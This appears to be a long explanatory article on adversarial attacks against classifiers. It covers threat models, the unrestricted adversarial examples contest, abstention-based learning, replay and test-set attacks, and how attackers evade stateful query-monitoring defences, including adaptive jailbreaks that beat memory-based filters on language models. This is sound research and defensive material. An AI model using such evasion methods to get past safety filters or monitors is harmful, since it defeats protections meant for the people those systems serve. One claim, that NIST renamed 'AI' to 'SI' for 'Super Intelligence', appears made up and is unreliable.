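In these terms, a spam email padded with innocent words is an exploratory integrity attack. Gilmer and colleagues, who extend the exploratory part of this taxonomy, credit Barreno and colleagues with distinguishing a spammer who wants to deliver a particular message from one who would settle for any message. The standard definition resembles the first case, because the attacker has to work with the input they receive.

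Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of inputs that an attacker might be able to submit. In the two most restrictive, the attacker receives a random starting point and must change it in a way that either no one can detect or preserves its content. In the other three, the attacker has no assigned starting point and can submit anything that looks like a real input, anything with the required content (such as a working malicious program), or anything at all.

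The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that make predictions, the goals are to disrupt the service, cause wrong outputs or extract private information. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around restrictions on what a model will help with.

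It also lists six capabilities an attacker of a predictive system might have, including control over training data, control over test inputs and the ability to query the model. None of the six is a limit on computing power or on the number of attempts. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to tolerate, because this depends on the use. A developer who adopts these categories therefore still has to choose the limits and the tolerable risk needed to state a guarantee like the one for signatures.

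On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, for public comment until December 18. According to the abstract, Vassilev and colleagues still classify attacks by machine learning method, stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main change is a focus on agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or running commands. The 2025 edition covered the security of agents in less than a page, while the draft has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST also replaced the term "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

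### The two definitions compared

| Choice | Standard definition of robustness | Signature forgery game |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input? | The tester draws the starting point at random, and the attacker picks the change | The attacker picks every message, including the one to forge |
| What does the attacker know? | Usually everything about the model | The method and the verification key, but not the signing key |
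| How much computing power? | Unlimited in the formula, but limited in actual tests | A stated number of steps, or polynomial time |
| How many attempts? | Any number of permitted changes to each starting point, but no choice of another one | Many signature requests, and as many private guesses as computing power allows |
| Can attempts be related? | Not across starting points, which the tester scores separately | Yes, each request can depend on earlier answers |
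| What counts as a win? | An error on that starting point, which adds to an average | One valid signature on a new message |
| What success rate is tolerable? | No fixed limit; researchers compare averages | Negligible, such as 1 in 280 trillion |

The standard definition gives the attacker more knowledge and, in theory, more computing power than the forgery game. But it is more lenient towards the defence about the choice of input, the use of earlier results and how often attacks may succeed. A good score under one definition therefore does not imply a good score under the other.

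This difference remains under another common measure of robustness. Carlini and colleagues describe measuring the size of the smallest change to each input that causes an error. Researchers report the average or median of these sizes, so this measure also summarises results over randomly drawn inputs.

### Where the analogy is weak

Classifiers in common use have no hardness assumption behind them. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography on this point, noting that widely used learning algorithms have no "information-theoretic" security proofs. That term usually means security against unlimited computing power, which digital signatures do not have either. But ordinary image classifiers lack the weaker kind of guarantee too. No one has shown that fooling them is as hard as factoring a large number, and an attacker can often do it in a few gradient steps. The proofs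 that do exist usually cover small changes around particular test images. (Learning theorists have studied models whose errors exist but are hard for a bounded attacker to find.)

A proof that some adversarial prompt will always succeed does not by itself show how much work an attacker needs to find it. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the limits of mathematical proof, to argue that no set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result showing that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Valid forgeries likewise exist for every signature scheme, but the schemes are still useful because attackers cannot find them. Vassilev and colleagues therefore still see value in adversarial testing before release, because fixing the easier attacks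 can make success require more resources than an attacker is willing to spend.

Classifiers also make mistakes without an attacker. A sound signature program accepts every genuine signature, but the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard misclassifies about 6% of unaltered images. An attacker who submitted such images at random would need about 16 on average to find an error, so this network would lose the forgery game, as would an undefended one. Because every classifier loses this game, it cannot help a developer choose between them, which is a practical reason to keep using averages.

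Cryptographers can also increase security with little extra computation. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work for an attacker who has to guess it, while the defender's work rises only slightly. Classifiers have no comparable way to gain robustness. In experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues, enormous increases in computation brought smaller and smaller gains in robust accuracy.

A developer who cannot build a model that withstands every attack can still respond to attacks as they happen. In June, NIST (2026) announced that a mathematical proof based on Gödel's logic supports a security model in which defenders continuously monitor and update AI systems. This changes the order of moves, because the defender can act again after seeing an attack. Such a defence works best when the first few successful attacks do little harm. A spam filter can let some messages through before an update,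 but a face recognition system at a secure building may have to stop the first intruder.

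## What changes when the attacker chooses the input or the distribution?

If the attacker can choose the starting point as well as the change to it, the average in the expected worst-case risk becomes a maximum:

$$\max_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The first maximum runs over every labelled input the attacker could start from. As with the full worst case, a single error the attacker can reach reduces the robust accuracy to zero.

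An attacker who can choose any test distribution is just as powerful, because they can pick one that produces the same misclassified input every time. The average loss under that distribution equals the maximum above. The standard definition rules this out by limiting how far each input can move.

The average is still informative about attackers who have only a limited choice of starting points. In Goodfellow's example of a guarded building, the intruders have to start from their own faces. Suppose the face recognition system has a robust accuracy of 95%, so 5% of people could fool it with the right glasses. In a group of 20 random people, the chance that at least one could fool it is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. At a robust accuracy of 99.9%, the chance is about 2%. A group that can test the system in private could still recruit someone with a suitable face, but that person would also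 need the skills for the job.

Goodfellow contrasts this with a detector of fake images that is right 99% of the time. Someone who wants to damage a political cause can choose from many fakes and upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one passes. The detector's average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk from this attacker, who needs only one image to pass and may not care which. The detector's approval could even make the image more credible.

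### Five kinds of freedom

The five kinds of attacker that Gilmer and colleagues distinguish differ in what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Is there a starting point? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An indistinguishable change | Yes, drawn from the data distribution | A photograph with added noise that no viewer can detect |
| A content-preserving change | Yes, drawn from the data distribution | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright detector |
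| A non-suspicious input | No | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition without alarming the guards |
| A content-constrained input | No | A spam email, which can take any form that still advertises the product |
| An unconstrained input | No | Anything a thief shows to a stolen phone to unlock it by face recognition |

Someone streaming a boxing match to viewers who want to avoid the fee has to show that match, but can visibly alter the picture because those viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so measuring its distance from an original makes little sense.

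An attack's category depends on the surroundings as well as the model. If no guards are watching the cameras, a banned person no longer needs a disguise that looks natural, and the attack becomes unconstrained. Similarly, a voice assistant command hidden in a television advertisement has to sound innocent only if someone is listening. Physical limits apply separately, since the phone thief may show the camera anything but still has to be able to make it.

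The standard definition most closely matches indistinguishable changes, the only kind for which Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for instance by delaying detection. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one or a different starting point.

### Robust digits with altered backgrounds

A defence can fail completely when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes, even without choosing the starting point. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the limit it was designed for. Gilmer and colleagues dropped that limit and required only that the image still clearly show the original digit.

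Their first attack altered the background. They counted a pixel as part of the digit if it was within two steps, horizontally or vertically, of a bright pixel. The attack could change all other pixels in any way. The network's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

The other attack needed no knowledge of the network or its training data. It drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the network still gave the right answer. The median number of queries needed to cause an error was six.

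Neither result refutes the original claim, which covered only changes of up to 0.3. But a larger epsilon would not fix the problem, because a norm ball big enough to include the background changes would also include pictures of other digits, and its points would no longer share a label.

### Rare errors on a sphere

Attackers who can choose among ordinary inputs may find errors so rare that random testing would almost certainly miss them. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and other researchers studied an artificial task in which a classifier has to identify which of two concentric, high-dimensional spheres a point lies on. According to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019), the spheres' radii are 1 and 1.3, and points from each are equally common. A classifier can do this task perfectly by checking whether a point is more than, say,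 1.15 from the centre.

*Adversarial Spheres* reports that neural networks trained on this task had an error rate below 1 in 10 million on random points, and Gilmer and colleagues later gave the figure as below 1 in 100 million. At the second rate, finding an error by testing random points would take more than 100 million tries on average. An attacker searching deliberately could still find errors reliably, even when restricted to points exactly on the spheres. These points are all valid inputs with a known correct label, so the attacker can succeed without leaving the data distribution.

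As with strings of random bits, even very rare errors can be close to most inputs. Take a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, where two random points are typically about 1.41 apart. Suppose all the errors lie in one round cap, like the ice around a pole. No other arrangement of the same total size keeps errors further from the rest of the sphere. If the cap covers 1% of the sphere, a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it. If the cap covers a million times less, 1 part in 100 million, the distance is still only about 0.25.

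The networks in the experiment were already nearly as robust in the $L_2$ norm as their error rates allowed, so on this task they could become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

No one has shown that the same tight relationship holds for photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls the sphere result a warning about geometry and notes that real data may have much more structure than a uniform sphere. It concludes that the result alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

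Gilmer and his co-authors disagreed about what a developer should do. Most of them argued for reducing errors on ordinary and randomly altered images, because a classifier that errs on a larger volume of inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, replied in the same paper that volume usually does not matter, because some attacks lead straight to errors that occupy no volume, just as a line occupies no area. He thought it mattered more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

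The sphere experiment partly supports both positions. Fewer errors meant more robustness, but an attacker could still find the few that remained.

### A contest with unrestricted attackers

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that gave attackers almost complete freedom but made the defender's task much easier. A model would label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It could abstain as often as it liked on attackers' images, but a single confident mistake would defeat it.

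Attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggested new photographs, 3D graphics, edited composites and images from generative models. Attackers would also have the model and its training code.

Without a norm ball, the organizers needed another way to establish the correct label. They planned to show each picture to several people and count it only if all of them agreed on the label. This rule excluded pictures such as a bird riding a bicycle. The organizers chose the task because people find it easy and because they believed existing methods could already classify ordinary test images without error, which a model would need to do to have any chance in the contest.

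A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the organizers required models to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly and let them abstain on the rest. Defenders could therefore reject anything that looked unusual, which the organizers considered acceptable. But attackers could privately run the published model on thousands of new, ordinary photographs and submit any that it got wrong. To withstand this attack, the model would have to classify most of those photographs without a single confident mistake.

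The organizers planned to select promising defences, offer a small prize for breaking each one, and publish successful attacks every week. Any new defence would have to withstand all the images that attackers had already submitted. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the total prize money, without needing a proof of security. Survival would have shown only that motivated people had failed to find an error in that time, not that no error existed.

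The main contest appears never to have started. The organizers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: small pixel changes within an $L_\infty$ limit, small changes measured by the $L_2$ norm, and rotations and shifts. The leaderboard in the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives each model's accuracy after it abstains on 20% of the images:

| Model and task | Unaltered images | Rotations and shifts | $L_\infty$ attack | $L_2$ attack |
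|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained by Mądry and colleagues' method | 100% | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Birds and bicycles, undefended network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Birds and bicycles, entry by Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li (January 2019) | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Birds and bicycles, entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

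Training the digit model against small pixel changes did not protect it against other harmless changes, such as rotations and shifts, which fits the background experiment. On birds and bicycles, Qin and Uesato's entry met the organizers' condition for moving on to the main contest. According to a status note, dated April 2020 in a copy on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the organizers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the contest. In December 2025, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* listing still gave September 17, 2020 as the date of the repository's last change.

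The contest therefore never tested whether a model could survive 90 days of unrestricted attacks. The perfect warm-up score is poor evidence that one could, because the warm-up attacks were fixed and defenders knew them in advance. Brown and colleagues had predicted that some entries would do well by fitting these attacks but would fail against others.

### Learning when to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a learner can limit its mistakes on a test set even if an attacker chooses every input in it. The classifier may abstain, as in the contest, and it sees the whole unlabeled test set before deciding which inputs to answer.

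The learner needs to be able to abstain because the training data may contain no information about the attacker's inputs. In the extreme case, if every training example were the same picture, no method could reliably label arbitrary new pictures.

Abstention is not enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" everywhere else, and all the training examples are "no". The interval must lie in one of the gaps between training examples, but the examples don't determine which one. If the learner answers "no" in every gap, an attacker who knows the interval can choose every test input from inside it, and every answer will be wrong. Abstaining in every gap prevents these errors but also rejects nearly all ordinary inputs.

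Seeing the test set solves this problem. The learner can abstain in any gap with more than, say, ten test inputs and answer "no" in the others. The interval lies in only one gap, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes. An attacker who puts many inputs in the interval reveals its location, and the learner abstains there.

The general result relies on several assumptions:

- **Training data:** the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and have correct labels.
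- **Correct rule:** the rule that determines the correct labels belongs to a known class of possible rules, and it is the same in training and testing.
- **Complexity:** the class has a finite VC dimension, $d$. This is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without containing the middle one.

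The learner first trains a classifier on $n$ examples. Then $n$ ordinary test inputs are drawn, and the attacker may replace any number of them with any other inputs. The attacker knows the classifier, the correct rule, the training data and the learner's algorithm. Finally, the learner sees the altered test set and chooses which inputs to reject.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every test set the attacker could choose. The classifier answers wrongly on at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of the attacker's test set, and its rejection rule would exclude at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of the original test inputs, where

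$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, not a change to an input. For intervals, with 100,000 training examples and $\delta = 1\%$, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 2.7%.

The theorem sets no fixed limit on how many of the attacker's own inputs the classifier rejects. If the attacker replaces the whole test set with strange inputs, the classifier may be right to reject them all. But the attacker cannot use this to get many ordinary inputs rejected, because the theorem limits those rejections whatever else is in the test set.

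### How the algorithm finds suspicious inputs

The learner's algorithm, Rejectron, searches for a second rule that fits the training data as well as the trained classifier does but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search. It stops when every rule that fits the training data this well disagrees with the classifier on remaining inputs amounting to at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of the whole test set.

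Few mistakes remain because the correct rule is in the class and fits the training data perfectly. If the classifier were still wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of the test set, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it probably rejects few ordinary test inputs, which come from the same distribution.

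Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. The attacker took one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each example, slightly changing one pixel in each copy. These copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, an existing network that can abstain but does not use the test set to decide when, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the attacked test set.

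The simplified algorithm trained a second model to distinguish training images from test images, then rejected the images that most clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few mistakes on the rest. The demonstration was small, and its attacker did not try to evade the second model. The theorem covers attackers who adapt, but only for the full algorithm.

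### What the guarantee costs

This protection requires more training data. Without an attacker, the number of training examples needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon$. Against arbitrary test inputs, it grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 100 times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can do substantially better.

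The bound is also of little use for large neural networks. With 100,000 examples, it rises to about 59% for a VC dimension of 1,000 and passes 100% at about 2,800. Large networks usually have far higher VC dimensions. Developers also cannot be sure that any setting of a network's parameters matches the correct rule exactly.

If the best rule in the class is wrong on up to a fraction $\eta$ of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its rejection rate on ordinary inputs will both be below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. Even for $\eta = 2\%$, this limit is 5%.

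Some systems also cannot wait for a whole test set, such as a door with face recognition, which has to respond to each visitor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website could classify images immediately and run the algorithm once a day to flag suspicious ones for review. This would limit how long a harmful image stayed up but would not stop it from appearing.

### Later results on computation

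Rejectron also requires a learner that can find the rule with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples. This is NP-hard for many simple classes of rules. Researchers have since studied which classes a learner can handle in reasonable time.

Instead of rejecting individual inputs, a system might accept or reject the test set as a whole. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that this is no easier in general than rejecting individual inputs. They showed how to turn any efficient method for rejecting whole test sets into an efficient method for rejecting individual inputs. Their conversion uses the whole-set method to split the inputs into regions, and rejects regions that contain many test inputs but almost no training inputs.

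Because of this equivalence, earlier evidence that the task is hard also applies here. Even for halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a single flat boundary, an efficient method would solve a problem that computer scientists have long believed to be intractable. This evidence applies when the training distribution can be anything. However, Klivans and colleagues found that a learner can learn halfspaces efficiently, with no assumptions about the training or test distribution, if it can request correct labels for inputs of its choice before seeing the test set.

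Another approach is to assume that the training data has a simple distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) studies rules such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)" on strings of $m$ random bits. For a rule with $s$ bracketed terms, the best earlier method took roughly $m^{\sqrt{s}}$ time. The new method takes roughly $m^{\log^2 s}$, which grows far more slowly for large $s$. The test inputs can still come from any distribution. Like other results about random bits, this one does not carry over directly to photographs.

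*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach from classifiers to systems that learn to act by imitating an expert. These systems may stop when their surroundings differ too much from those in training.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to see the test set in advance. Ordinary inputs arrive one by one, and an attacker can insert any number of others among them. The learner answers or abstains, then finds out the correct label. Abstaining counts against the learner only when the input is an ordinary one.

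If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, the number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to $d^2 \log T$, where $T$ is the total number of inputs, so going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles the bound. The expected number of ordinary inputs on which the learner abstains grows at most in proportion to $d$. If the learner cannot abstain, an attacker who controls the sequence can cause an unlimited number of mistakes, even when the correct rule is a threshold, such as "yes" for every number above some unknown value.

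The result is harder to extend to a learner who does not know the distribution of ordinary inputs. The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) corrects part of the original argument for that case. It also gives a method for thresholds when some labels are randomly wrong, but this method again requires knowing that distribution. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (November 2026) examines how far a learner can reduce mistakes without abstaining more often on ordinary inputs.

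These guarantees depend on the learner receiving the correct label after every input. A spam filter gets something close to this when users report messages it missed, but a fake-image detector may never receive corrections for its mistakes.

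## What changes when the attacker can repeat an input that worked?

Most classifiers do not change while they are in use. Their developers train them, fix the parameters and release them, so an input that causes an error today will cause the same error tomorrow. An attacker can exploit this without altering any input or knowing how the model works:

1. Submit ordinary, unaltered inputs one at a time.
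2. Check each answer, and stop searching when the model makes an error.
3. Submit the input that caused the error again, as many times as needed.

The first two steps make up the test set attack, and the third is replay. The search takes no technical skill. Gilmer and colleagues looked on Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that identifies hot dogs in photographs. Users had fooled it with ordinary objects, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, and with a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

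### The error rate under attack

Goodfellow estimated how often a model errs under this attack. Suppose the attacker can submit $m$ inputs and the model's ordinary error rate is $r$. Let $N$ be the average number of tries needed to find an error. The attacker always makes one try. With probability $1-r$ it finds nothing and they are back where they started, so $N = 1 + (1-r)N$, which gives $N = 1/r$. They then spend the remaining $m - 1/r$ queries on replay, and every one of these causes an error. The error rate under attack is therefore about

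$$\tilde{r} \approx \frac{m - 1/r}{m} = 1 - \frac{1}{rm}$$

Goodfellow's example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary error rate of 2% and an attacker who can make 10,000 queries. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find an error and then repeats it about 9,950 times, which raises the error rate to about 99.5%. Without replay, the same 10,000 queries would cause about 200 errors. For any ordinary error rate $r$ above zero, the error rate with replay approaches 100% as the number of queries grows.

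To hold the error rate under attack to 5%, the attacker's search must take 9,500 of the 10,000 queries, so $r$ must be about 1 in 9,500. Goodfellow rounds this to 1 in 10,000. He suspects that on many tasks even the best possible classifier would make mistakes far more often than that, in which case no deterministic classifier could be reasonably secure on them.

His formula is an approximation because it assumes every search takes the average time, when some attackers succeed sooner. It works well when the average search is much shorter than $m$, but becomes inaccurate when the two are close. If $r$ is 1 in 20,000, it gives an impossible error rate of minus 100%.

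For an exact figure, note that query number $t$ causes an error if the attacker has found one by then, which has probability $1-(1-r)^t$. Averaging this over all $m$ queries gives

$$\tilde{r} = 1 - \frac{(1-r)\left(1-(1-r)^m\right)}{rm}$$

For 10,000 queries, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Ordinary error rate | Goodfellow's formula | Exact average | Attackers who find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
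| 1 in 50 | 99.5% | 99.5% | Nearly all |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 90% | Nearly all |
| 1 in 9,500 | 5% | 38% | 65% |
| 1 in 97,000 | Below zero | 5% | 10% |

To keep the average to 5%, the model therefore needs an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 97,000, roughly ten times stricter than Goodfellow's figure. Even then, about one attacker in ten finds an error, and those who do cause errors on about half of their queries on average.

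The attack is weaker if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. Goodfellow approximates this by dividing $r$ by the number of classes. With an ordinary error rate of 2%, the search takes an average of 500 tries for 10 classes and 50,000 for 1,000 classes. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a separate class, he considers the attack ineffective even against an undefended model.

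### Why robust training does not stop replay

Adversarial training reduces the number of inputs for which a small change causes an error. The test set attack uses unaltered inputs, so the number of tries it needs depends only on the ordinary error rate, which adversarial training often raises. Based on accuracy on unaltered images, the attack needs about 19 tries on average to find an error in the undefended CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, and about 16 in the most robust one.

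Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, have the same weakness. The proof shows that no permitted change to a particular image will alter the model's answer, but that answer may already be wrong. The certified network on the leaderboard misclassifies more than half of unaltered images, so an attacker needs about two tries on average to find an error. The network's stability can even help the attacker, because if no small change alters a wrong answer, the attacker can vary the image slightly each time and still cause the error.

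Goodfellow notes that attackers can speed up the search for an input that works by submitting adversarial examples made for other models, which cause errors more often than ordinary inputs do. Robust training helps a model resist more of these examples. But if the attacker has thousands of queries, it makes little difference whether the search takes 5 tries or 20.

Abstaining on difficult inputs doesn't change the calculation much either. The model makes fewer mistakes, but the attacker can still replay any input that causes one. A stochastic classifier makes replay less reliable, because an input that worked once may not work again.

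### Fewer errors or a changing model?

Gilmer and colleagues use the test set attack to argue for reducing ordinary errors. Every defence they surveyed had some test error, so it was vulnerable to this attack. They cite eleven papers whose defences increase test error, which makes the defended models more vulnerable to it than undefended ones. They conclude that developers should assume a defence that increases test error makes a system less secure, unless the developers can explain why the added error is worthwhile for a specific threat.

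Goodfellow, who had dissented in that paper, went further in his own article the following year. He argued that reducing errors only delays the attacker, who will eventually find one and can then use it indefinitely. In his view, any fixed model is a "sitting duck", even if it is stochastic or can abstain, so a secure model has to keep changing while it is in use.

As Goodfellow acknowledges, developers have a good reason to keep a model fixed, because they can then test it thoroughly before release. Updates sometimes ruin a model, and no one yet knows how to check in advance that a training procedure will keep producing good updates indefinitely. There is also a limit to how much updates can change a model, because it still has to classify ordinary inputs correctly.

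### The memorisation defence

Goodfellow proposed a deliberately simple classifier to show that a changing system can do better. It stores every input it receives and abstains when one is repeated. In the CIFAR-10 example, an attacker who replays an error gets one mistake followed by thousands of abstentions. An attacker who submits 10,000 different images causes about 200 mistakes. The error rate under attack is no higher than the ordinary 2%, compared with 99.5% for the same classifier without a memory.

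This partly reconciles the two positions. Halving the ordinary error rate halves the number of errors the attacker can cause if the defender remembers earlier inputs, but otherwise it only doubles the length of a short search.

Abstaining on repeated inputs is acceptable in some systems. A spam filter, for example, can treat a message as spam whenever the classifier abstains. Where the model has to answer, Goodfellow suggests that it could choose a random label for a repeated input. With ten classes, an attacker who wants one particular label would then get it only 10% of the time. However, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker who would settle for any mistake could submit the same image twice. A random label is usually wrong, so this defence could create an error on an image that the model had classified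 correctly.

Goodfellow did not intend the memorisation defence for real use, and it has several serious weaknesses:

- **Near-duplicates:** the attacker can change one pixel before each replay. The defender can respond by rejecting close matches as well as exact ones, but then has to decide how close is too close.
- **Honest duplicates:** if a company sends the same newsletter to two customers, the filter will abstain on the second copy. Benchmarks rarely reveal this problem because their images are nearly all different.
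- **Stockpiled errors:** an attacker with a copy of the model can collect errors privately and submit each one once. At an error rate of 2%, finding 10,000 different errors takes about 500,000 ordinary images. The attacker can then cause an error with every query.

Goodfellow hoped that later defences would overcome the last problem by changing unpredictably, so that an attacker's copy would soon be out of date. He expected that a changing model would need other measures too, such as limiting the number of queries, and asking for correct labels when the system detects suspicious activity. He warned that any one measure might show no benefit until the others were in place.

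### Stateful defences

The memorisation defence is a simple stateful defence. Researchers have since built more practical ones, mostly to stop attackers from searching for a small change to a chosen image that fools the model. An attacker with only black-box access typically has to submit thousands of slightly different versions of the image to learn which changes help. Honest users rarely do this, so a defender can look for groups of similar queries.

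*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first defence of this kind. The defence stores each user's recent queries and compares every new image with the 50 most similar ones. It measures similarity with a neural network trained to treat a picture as much the same after a small rotation or a change in brightness. If the average difference between the new image and those 50 is too small, the system bans the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.

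Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but the system first detected them 288 and 6,377 times on average. An attacker would need a new account after each detection. The best attack the researchers designed specifically for this defence reduced detections to 97, but it succeeded 76% of the time.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not stop the test set attack. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who accepts any error would need about 13 ordinary images to find one, and these need not resemble one another. The defence also fails if the attacker obtains the model's parameters, and it cannot detect attacks prepared entirely on another model. It can limit replay, but it compares each image with 50 earlier ones, so an attacker could probably repeat an error dozens of times before losing an account.

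Banning accounts has little effect if attackers can easily open new ones. The system in *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore keeps a single memory for all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning the people who sent them. It reduces each image to a short fingerprint made from many small segments of the image. Two nearly identical images have many segments in common, so their fingerprints largely match. Looking up a fingerprint is fast even when the memory contains millions of images.

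Blacklight detected most of the attacks within two to six queries. Attackers who continued after detection never succeeded against Blacklight, whereas 78% to 100% of such attacks succeeded against the defence from Chen and colleagues. Blacklight's memory is finite, so the defender has to clear it every day or two. An attacker who has already found an error could reuse it after each reset.

Li and colleagues also tested several ways of evading Blacklight and found it highly robust, but Feng and colleagues later developed stronger attacks. They observed that each rejection reveals how similar queries can be before the system rejects them, and used this information to make their queries just different enough to avoid rejection. Against four stateful defences, including Blacklight, the success rate of the best attacks rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

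When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, but every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining two stateful defences did not stop the attacks either.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that considers the order of queries as well as their similarity. Frames from a surveillance camera are nearly identical, so a defence based on similarity alone might mistake them for an attack. But an attacker, unlike a camera, uses the model's last answer to choose the next input. The detector first groups similar queries, using secret random numbers to make evasion harder. It then checks whether the model's scores for each group follow a pattern over time.

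Lee and colleagues report that their method detected up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms on at most 6% of honest sequences, and that it withstood the attack from Feng and colleagues. A 6% false alarm rate may still be too high for a busy service. If one sequence in a thousand were an attack, the system would raise about 60 false alarms for each real attack.

Filters that block harmful requests to language models have shown a similar pattern. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that adding a memory reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%. But attackers who adapted to the defence reached success rates of up to 100%, and an attacker could also make the defence block honest users.

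### When is it cheap to search for an error?

Goodfellow's formula counts queries but assigns no other penalty to a failed one. His examples of the guarded door and the fake-image detector show how much this omission matters.

An intruder who fails at the door may be arrested, and would look even more suspicious returning with a different pair of patterned glasses. If robust accuracy is 95%, a randomly chosen intruder has at most a 5% chance of getting in on the first try and may never get a second try, so average robust accuracy is a useful measure of deterrence.

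Someone uploading fakes from anonymous accounts faces almost no risk. If the detector misses 1% of fakes, they have an even chance of getting one past it within 69 uploads. A fixed detector will then approve that image every time someone checks it.

Remembering past images would not help a detector much, because honest users share popular pictures too. A detector that abstained on every repeated image would give no answer on the pictures people most want to check. Goodfellow also doubts that detectors of fake images can work in the long run. With enough data and computation, fakes could become statistically identical to real images, and no detector could then do better than guessing. He suggests that cryptographic signatures on genuine media might be more useful.

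Query limits can make it harder for an attacker to find an error in an online system by trying repeatedly. Honest users often need only a few answers, while an attacker facing a 2% error rate needs about 50 queries on average. With a limit of ten queries per account, the attacker would need about five accounts on average. That is an obstacle if each account requires an identity check, but not if it requires only an email address. Charging for queries has a similar effect.

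None of these limits apply if the attacker can search for errors on their own copy of the system.

### Reuse across copies and models

Developers often install the same model on many devices, and an input that fools one copy will fool the others. Suppose a company sells a malware detector that runs on a million laptops. An attacker can buy one copy, find a malicious program that it misses, and send that program to every other customer. A memory of past inputs on each laptop would not stop this, because each laptop receives the program only once. The copies would have to share their memories or differ enough to make different mistakes.

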